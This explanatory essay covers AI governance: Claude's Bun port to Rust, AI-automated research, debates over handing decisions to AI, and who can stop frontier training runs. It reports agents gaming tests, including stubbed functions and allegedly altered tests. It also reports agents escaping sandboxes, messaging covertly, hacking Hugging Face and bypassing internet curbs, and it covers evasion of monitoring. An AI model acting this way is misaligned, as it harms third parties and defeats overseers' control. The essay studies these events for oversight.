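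Gédéon and Segerie built a small prototype to recognise flowers in photographs. They used a trained network to cut the pictures into parts, then trained one small network to detect petals and another to detect the disk at a flower's centre. A further network combined the two to find flower heads, with 85% accuracy. The full system correctly sorted 76% of a set in which half the pictures belonged to the flower category, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of similar size and 50% for guessing. The modular version made three times as many errors as the ordinary network, and it still relied on trained networks for all recognition. The prototype tested whether people can assemble a recogniser from meaningful parts, but not whether a language model can write one in plain code.

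Gédéon and Segerie saw a risk that the program would grow too large. When they asked Claude to extend a diagram of visual concepts to cover new images, the diagram kept growing in proportion to the number of images. They hoped that Claude could periodically reorganise it, which amounts to the factorization that Flint thinks training lacks. Stockfish's contributors improved their program without much growth, but chess has fixed rules and a clear measure of success. Interpreting photographs has neither, and conversation is even less well defined.

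Whether to trust the model that writes the code is a separate problem. One reader mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves. Malicious code can look like an honest mistake, so reviewers who want to exclude sabotage have to catch practically every bug. The same reader suggested strict coding rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require a provable limit on how many times most loops repeat and forbid functions that call themselves. Such rules make some faults easier to find but rule out some convenient ways of programming.

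In a discussion of a similar idea, a supporter answered that people can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician. The comparison helps only where people can state exactly what they want, as in a proof, which has a precise claim and fixed rules for checking each step. Nobody has stated precisely what a helpful assistant should do in every conversation, so reviewers would have to judge whether the code does something sensible as well as whether it does what its author claims. The supporter conceded that the model would still have to be willing to write code without hiding backdoors that people couldn't detect. Gédéon and Segerie adopted the working assumption that models wouldn't deliberately deceive people in this way. Their plan also needs laboratories not to release the powerful models directly, an arrangement they described as very unstable.

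### A million lines in eleven days

When Gédéon and Segerie wrote, language models couldn't program well enough to make the loop practical. By 2026 they could produce large programs quickly. The clearest example comes from Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, which gets over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, mainly to prevent recurring memory errors. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his own employer's model.

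The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once. For each task, one copy wrote the code, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

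The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the initial translation took about two days. None of it worked at first. Compiling it produced about 16,000 errors, and some copies of Claude replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner changed the instructions. After eleven days the new version passed the whole test suite on every platform, and he merged it, adding just over a million lines. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

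He read "a lot of the code" himself alongside the original, though not all of it, and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies. A careful reader who covered 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read a million lines once. Keeping up with Claude at its peak of 1,300 lines a minute would have taken more than 150 such readers.

Jiacai Liu (2026) objected soon after the merge that Claude had both written and reviewed the code, and that no human had read it in full. He added that tests cover known behaviour and can miss faults in error handling, in unusual conditions or when several operations run at once. Sumner later reported 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), all since fixed. One is especially relevant to readable AI because readers could understand every word of the faulty line and still be wrong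 about what it did. In the original, the line added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of released programs, so the file never got added. The fault didn't appear in the developers' own test builds.

The tests are also disputed. Sumner says he did not skip or delete any, while critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say some were altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, and some alterations would be reasonable. For example, one old test expected an error on very deeply nested data and failed because the new version could handle it. But if the same process can change both the program and its tests, somebody has to check the tests too.

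Rust did give reviewers some help of the kind Conjecture had in mind. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory. These marks narrow the search for memory errors, but they don't show where the program's logic is wrong.

*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) dates the stable release to 20 August, more than three months after the merge. Review and repair took up part of that time, but the release also contained many new features, so the delay isn't a reliable measure of how long checking takes. Piirainen's figures in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* show the pressure on reviewers more clearly. In one month, an automated account made 15,800 changes to the code and Sumner made 790, while over 5,000 pull requests were open. Sumner said that most proposals now came from "Claude prompting Claude".

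At the port's price per line, Gédéon and Segerie's 100 million lines of code would cost about $16 million to write, far less than training a leading model. Reading them all once, at 500 lines an hour, would take about 100 working years, a twentieth of the labour that went into Cyc. A large organisation could manage that, but it would be much harder to keep reading the code as it changed and to understand how millions of pieces that each make sense alone behave together.

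The Bun port also had two advantages that a general AI system would lack. It had a working original designed by people, and a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Willison (2026) credits the test suite with letting AI automate much of the port. A trained language model could serve as the original for a readable replacement, and its answers could supply tests, but people can't read its weights as they could read Bun's Zig code.

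One commenter on constructability suggested a modest test. Researchers could try to build a readable program that does the same job as one of the small language models that write simple children's stories. They could then check whether inspecting the code lets them guarantee something about how the child and parent characters treat each other, without writing that behaviour in as a fixed rule. The cost of writing code no longer prevents such an experiment, and failure would be informative because these stories use only a small part of the language and knowledge that a general assistant needs.

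## Can people stay in charge when AI does much of the development?

Most people who want humans to stay in control of AI accept that it is trained rather than written by hand, provided that people direct the work. But AI systems now do so much of that work at the leading companies that it is hard to check whether people still direct it.

### How much of the work AI does

AI's share of development is easiest to measure in code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This counts only the merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it may be too low because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. But the figure doesn't measure how closely people directed the work. It could be 80% for an engineer who specifies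 every function or for one who tells Claude to fix whatever is slow.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculated what the increase would imply if each line were as good as before. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

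In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in a post on the pace of AI development. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Supervision can range from close direction to a glance at the result. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

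In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities". Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

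The companies produced all of these figures about themselves. METR did the most thorough outside check, examining Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

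This is newer than Anthropic's own finding that its pace had not shown a sustained doubling. METR (2026) had already questioned the company's assessments in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. METR also thought Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

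The doubling is uncertain. It rests largely on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't properly examine the rest of the case. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

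METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant, so a doubling in the pace of improvement doesn't mean that AI runs the laboratory. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how well Claude judges what to do next in a research project. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better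 only about 20% of the time. So the models are getting better at correcting a project that has gone wrong, but a good researcher still usually chooses better.

### Proposals for limits

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that then do the same. BOL News reports that Bengio fears people could lose meaningful oversight of such systems. In a post on 11 September, he discussed AI agents that had allegedly tried to evade safeguards, cheated on their tasks and coordinated in ways nobody had asked for.

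The words "fully autonomous" make Bengio's ban easier to accept but limit its effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they haven't reached full autonomy, so neither would have to change anything yet. The ban also wouldn't have prevented the acceleration that METR measured, which came mainly from AI assisting people.

The Future of Life Institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), asked for more in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe, as Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already urged. Brakel was responding to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which a group of heads of state issued on 28 September. By his account, it was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies couldn't manage the risks of AI alone. He welcomed the leaders' call for an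 international institution, but he also wanted binding oversight and no legal shield for the companies.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which about 1,337 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies also ask the US government to help them pace AI progress. Anthropic's own reasoning may help explain why employees would want this. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks stopping alone would mostly change who is in the lead.

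In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) separates development that governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they should manage. A prohibition needs a precise definition and practical enforcement, whereas management can allow for grey areas. Human direction is hard to place in either category because its supporters want to prohibit development without it, but people can direct a project closely, loosely or only on paper.

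### "Handoverism"

The proposals assume that people should stay in charge. This became a public dispute in late 2026, and critics called the plan to let AI systems take over decisions "handoverism". On 25 November the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that people at Anthropic commonly believed humanity should cede some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and Anthropic's denial.

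Amodei replied the same day that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". In the full reply, which thezvi reprints, he compared government by AI to autocracy and argued that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if autocrats made faster or better decisions. He considered automating particular tasks, such as driving or writing software, a separate matter and had mixed views on it. He wrote that Anthropic doubted Claude could safely develop one frontier model after another on its own if people didn't properly supervise or understand the work.

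Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written shortly before that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, Amodei similarly accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

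Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the same complaint about Amodei, arguing that a democratic process would start by deciding whether anyone should build such a technology at all, and that he has already made that decision for everyone else. His reply doesn't answer this, since he discusses who should govern AI once it exists.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that "it is very important that we hand off most high-stakes decisions to AI". The writer would wait until the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, and would choose systems that keep reflecting on their values and revising them. Much of the argument depends on these conditions, because developers can't yet vouch for what a capable model aims at.

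An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle," but organisations that bet on AI have done better than those that didn't, so he expects them to keep handing more over to it. If he is right, a company could hand over most of its decisions without anyone deciding that it should. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to prevent this by using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep people in control. Mowshowitz liked Barak's essay but objected that the approach requires a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

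People in this dispute often mean different things by "handing over" to AI. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for comment, separates handing over decisions from handing over trust. One of its writers explained to a reader that someone who plans to rely on AI as soon as possible can truthfully say there will always be a "Human in the Loop", because people will still make the important decisions. But if those people depend on AI for everything they know about a decision, they have already handed over trust, and a rule that only requires a human signature would not prevent that.

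### Could "human-directed" be a rule?

An inspector would need something more definite than a promise to keep people in charge. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and proposes 14 measures for tracking automation and its effects. Some of these measures would help an inspector apply three possible criteria: who sets the goals, who approves each training run, and who can explain the changes.

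The easiest criterion to meet is that people set the goals. An inspector could read research plans, interview the people who chose them and use a survey, suggested by Chan and colleagues, of how far AI takes part in decisions such as which research to pursue. But a person could write "make the next model better at programming" and leave everything else to AI. Anthropic ran an experiment close to this in April 2026. People chose a problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The project would meet the criterion even though people had little part in the research.

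Approval is easier to verify. A developer could list the actions that AI systems may take without permission, another measure from Chan and colleagues, and an inspector could compare computing logs with signed approvals. A large run without a signature would be a clear violation. It would be harder to tell whether approvers had reviewed the proposals carefully. An inspector could look at how long they took, what they read and how often they refused. A better test would be to add deliberately flawed proposals to the queue without warning the approvers, and count how many they stopped. Chan and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which an AI system follows instructions to sabotage research and the experimenters record how often the company's safeguards detect it.

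Being able to explain changes comes closest to what people mean by being in charge. Nobody can fully explain a model's weights, but engineers could still be expected to explain changes to the training code, data and methods. To test this, an inspector would pick merged changes at random and ask the responsible engineer, without AI help, what each one does, why the company needed it and what might go wrong. A small sample would be enough. If engineers couldn't explain 5% of all changes, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. So if they could explain all 60, that would be fairly good evidence that the share of changes they couldn't explain was below 5%, provided that the company couldn't prepare for the particular questions.

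Engineers may gradually lose the ability to pass such a test. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that after a handover, AI systems would consult people much as people now consult AI, for help with subjects they hadn't mastered and for opinions on proposals. One commenter replied that "evaluation is parasitic on prior execution", meaning that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. If they only review, their judgement declines without anyone noticing. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that researchers who are less directly involved in the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A company might therefore have to set aside some work for people to do unaided, to train its reviewers.

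### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of people a company needs for review is

reviewers = (changes per day × minutes per review) ÷ (minutes each reviewer can spend per day)

Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each used to merge two changes a day. A careful review takes 15 minutes, and a person can do about four hours of it a day before attention suffers. These numbers are illustrative. The 2,000 daily changes need 30,000 minutes of review, or 125 people working at that limit. If coding agents multiply the number of changes by eight, as they have multiplied Anthropic's lines of code, the company needs 1,000 reviewers, so every engineer would spend four hours a day reviewing. Another doubling would require twice as many reviewers as the company has engineers.

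The company could cut each review to two minutes, which would take about 133 people. A person would still approve every change, but could do little more than check that it looks normal. Or 100 people could properly review a tenth of the changes. If the company picked that tenth at random, any particular harmful change would have a 90% chance of going unreviewed. Having an AI system pick out the riskiest changes instead would probably catch more problems, but people would then be relying on the system to identify the risky ones.

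AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck. It found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that led to past incidents on its website. Automated review is therefore worth adding, but it shouldn't be the only check, because it would have missed the other two-thirds.

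Approving training runs takes much less labour. If the same company started ten large runs a week and three people spent four hours each on every proposal, review would take 120 hours a week, or six people working twenty hours each. A company could afford six reviewers however much of its code AI wrote. So a rule could reasonably require named people to approve every large run, along with any change to the safety tests or to what AI systems may do without permission. For other changes, inspectors could rely on random samples and records of how many defects were missed. A company would find it hard to satisfy such a rule with signatures alone, though the rule wouldn't guarantee that people understood everything.

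Human review still limits how fast a project can go. If people's decisions and reviews took up a tenth of the original working time and couldn't go any faster, the project could speed up at most tenfold, even if AI did everything else instantly. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The limit is desirable for anyone who wants development to stay at a pace people can follow, but a competitor can avoid it by skipping the reviews.

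### The objection that nobody could enforce a ban

Critics of Bengio's proposal object that governments would have to monitor AI training and computing equipment around the world. Anthropic, which would like the world to have the option of a pause, concedes that developers can hide training runs far more easily than armies can hide missile silos, and that anyone who continued in secret while others stopped could take the lead.

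Aguirre replies that advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Manufacturers could build controls into them, as they already do in phones that accept only approved operating software. A chip might connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or it might perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until a regulator renewed the permission. A ban would have to reach only the few organisations with enough chips to build a frontier model, not every programmer. Whether regulators could detect and verify large training runs is a separate technical problem.

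The reply is stronger for a cap on computation than for a rule about human direction, because a meter on a chip can count operations but can't show whether a person or an AI system designed an experiment. A cap on the size of training runs might also miss much of the acceleration at Anthropic, since METR found that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused it. Aguirre's controls could also meter the computation models use when they run, which would limit how much research AI systems could do.

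For that, inspectors would have to work inside the companies, as Amodei and OpenAI have proposed with embedded evaluators. METR's study suggests that the necessary records exist. METR's staff saw figures on code changes and spending on AI agents, saw internal documents about autonomous research, and held about 15 interviews. But Anthropic had invited them, withheld a few items as too sensitive, and could redact anything before publication. A company that had stopped directing its own research would have good reason not to invite inspectors, so inspectors enforcing a ban would need a legal right to see the same records.

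## Who decides on the largest training runs today?

The company that builds a frontier model usually holds all five powers over it, from starting the run to deciding who may use the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a clear example. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at its Stargate site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far. OpenAI chose what Astra would learn from and which answers to reward, and it sells access to the model but keeps the weights to itself. It also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first.

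### Why so few organisations can do this

Part of the reason is that the chips in a run need fast links between them. If a training step takes 20 seconds of calculation and exchanging the results takes another 20, the chips sit idle half the time and the run takes twice as long. Very fast links avoid this, and they are much cheaper over short distances, so developers prefer to put many chips on one site. A thousand small owners with the same total number of chips can't easily do the same job.

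Chips are scarce even for the largest buyers. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. The article also included an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing to run models for users. That would be 220,000 chips, leaving 80,000 for all other research during the run. A company with 50,000 chips would need a year to do what 200,000 could do in three months, and its rivals would have moved on by then. Newer chips are more powerful, so these counts aren't directly comparable with Astra's.

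Electricity limits who can house the chips, because few sites have enough power to spare for 100,000 of them. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that many need 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes use.

The largest training runs require a lot of capital. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each. The bill is 100,000 × 90 × 24 × $2, or about $430 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, not including a building to house them. The prices and the length of the run are illustrative, but the rental bill is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

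Skilled staff are scarce too, though they can move more easily than data centres. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* mentions John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left for Anthropic and within months joined Thinking Machines, a start-up that OpenAI's former technology chief had launched. People like him can take their knowledge of training to a new company, but it still has to get the chips and money.

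### Who decides inside the company

In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all its safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, rules it wrote for itself about which model abilities call for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then judged its own safeguards good enough for a release. The same company wrote the standard, tested the model against it and decided what should follow. It can also change the standard, and it announced in August that it would.

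The staff on call have the power to stop a run at short notice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitors that look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because work stops when people are unsure. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

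### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI introduced much of this after an incident in July 2026, when some of its AI agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could break into software, and most of the trouble came from a research model it had never meant to release. Copies of the model were working on separate tasks and were supposed to have no contact with one another and no open access to the internet, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and then a way to get online through it.

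The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models also hacked four other unnamed services.

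OpenAI owned the model and ran the test, but for days it didn't know what was happening. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and getting online in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how much that mattered, and the tests resumed. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know its agents were behind it. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to the attack a day later.

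By then the agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. That should worry anyone who relies on a central owner to switch off a dangerous system, since the system may control some of the machines the owner would use to do it. In this case OpenAI still stopped the tests and quarantined the model's weights. It says its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is based on tests OpenAI ran afterward.

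### Two pauses

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

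This was much less than a halt to all training. Fortune reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining. One reason to treat pretraining differently from reinforcement learning is that in pretraining a model only predicts text, whereas in reinforcement learning developers often let it run code and use tools, which it could use to break into computer systems.

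OpenAI gave its reasons when it announced the pause in August, but it didn't say which person or committee had made the decision. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always intended to act if it felt abilities were getting ahead of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which said around the same time that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its own report were followed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a strong financial interest in how it judged its own safety.

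The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on it. An agent in a training run had to find information about someone who had written a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested this with a question about the capital of France, got the right answer and sent 18 more questions.

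The monitors caught this, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and there was confusion about whether it ought to have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the staff took at least five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

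OpenAI considered the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but still abandoned training of the model involved. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further.

It is not entirely clear how long this pause lasted, because reports imply different start dates. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during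 the summer. Both dates could be right if OpenAI counts from the day it stopped the first run, in which case the wider pause lasted about six days.

OpenAI also decided when it was safe to resume. It set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, restarted training, and published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks later, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since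 patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

### Who outside the company could have stopped the runs?

OpenAI could stop its training because it controlled the machines, the weights and the staff, which is an advantage of having one owner. But outsiders depended on OpenAI to use that control. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, but Hugging Face had no say over OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but it also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

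Outsiders have the most power over a training run before it begins. A chip maker can decline to sell, a cloud provider can decline to rent, and a local authority or electricity company can delay a data centre by years. The US government can also block chip exports to foreign developers. None of these organisations is well suited to judging whether a particular run is safe. Once a developer has its chips and electricity, most of them have no further reason to ask what it is training.

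METR and Redwood investigated how the agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. They could embarrass OpenAI, and their findings may have helped it repair its defences, but they couldn't order it to do anything. OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had probed. President Trump was asked about AI in the same week and said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

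The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require AI companies to keep a working way to switch off, slow down or suspend their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu wanted it passed by the end of the year. Such a law might have helped on 20 September, when an automatic stop failed, though OpenAI could already shut down its models. Requiring a working switch also doesn't settle who may order a company to use it.

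Governments have more control over a model's release than over its training, because companies need access to their markets to sell it. The European Union, for instance, can order a developer to withdraw a model from sale. That power would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. Rules that apply only at release don't cover the months in which a company trains a model and tests it with some of its safeguards off.

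### What open-weight models change

Astra shows how much control over a model's use a developer would give up by publishing its weights. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs monitor what it does for customers and can halt a task partway through. Someone who had the weights could run the model without those programs and train it further until it stopped refusing. They could also adapt it to a rare language or a hospital's records without asking OpenAI, which is one of the main reasons people want open models.

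Open weights also spread some of the power over training, since anyone with enough chips can post-train a model they have downloaded. But these users can't change what the original developer chose to put into pretraining, or make the developer release a successor. If the developer stops releasing weights, users keep the old model and have to find someone else to pay for the next pretraining run, perhaps a publicly funded project.

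A pause like OpenAI's would have much less effect on an open model. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the model behind the July attack because it hadn't given them to anyone. If it had published them, it could have stopped its own tests, but other people's copies would have kept running.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" to those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making its rivals' open models sound dangerous. But if it is right, a closed developer that pauses gains only a limited time to prepare its defences before others can run similar systems without monitoring.

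## How does training across distant computers work, and how far has it got?

People who don't want to depend on a large company for the next pretraining run could pool their computers over the internet. Several groups have already trained models this way, but training the largest finished model took only about a thousandth of the computation used for a frontier model of 2025.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

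All the machines in an ordinary training run must start each step with the same updated weights. Each machine uses its own part of a batch of text to calculate how the weights should change, and the machines average these proposed changes, called gradients, to update the weights.

A gradient contains one number for every weight. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one exchange comes to 144 gigabytes. Over a 100 Mbit/s connection it takes

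144 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours

Over a run of 100,000 steps, the exchanges would take about 36 years. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, gives a speed of 500 Gbit/s for links inside a data centre, and at that speed each exchange would take 2.3 seconds.

Exchanging updates only every 500 steps cuts the 36 years to 640 hours, because the machines then need only 200 exchanges. Compressing the data in each exchange a hundredfold as well cuts the total to about 6.4 hours.

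This calculation counts sending each update once, but not receiving the average, and it ignores network delays, dropped connections and the time the machines spend calculating. It also assumes that every machine can hold the whole model, and that the model learns as much from each step as it would in a data centre. Many homes upload more slowly than 100 Mbit/s, and Epoch AI takes 60 Mbit/s as typical. With 32-bit numbers and traffic in both directions, Epoch AI calculates that ordinary training of DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over such connections.

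### Training separately, then averaging

Many of the internet projects build on a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train by itself for hundreds of steps between exchanges. This is the basic form of low-communication training, and each round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others.
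3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences from all the sites.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

With k sites, and θ standing for the weights, round t is

Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/k) × Σᵢ (θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = OuterOpt(θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, Δ⁽ᵗ⁾)

Suppose a single weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48. The differences are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, which average 0.04. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts that average from the starting weight, giving 0.46. Douillard and colleagues got better results from an outer optimiser with momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that has moved in the same direction for several rounds moves further.

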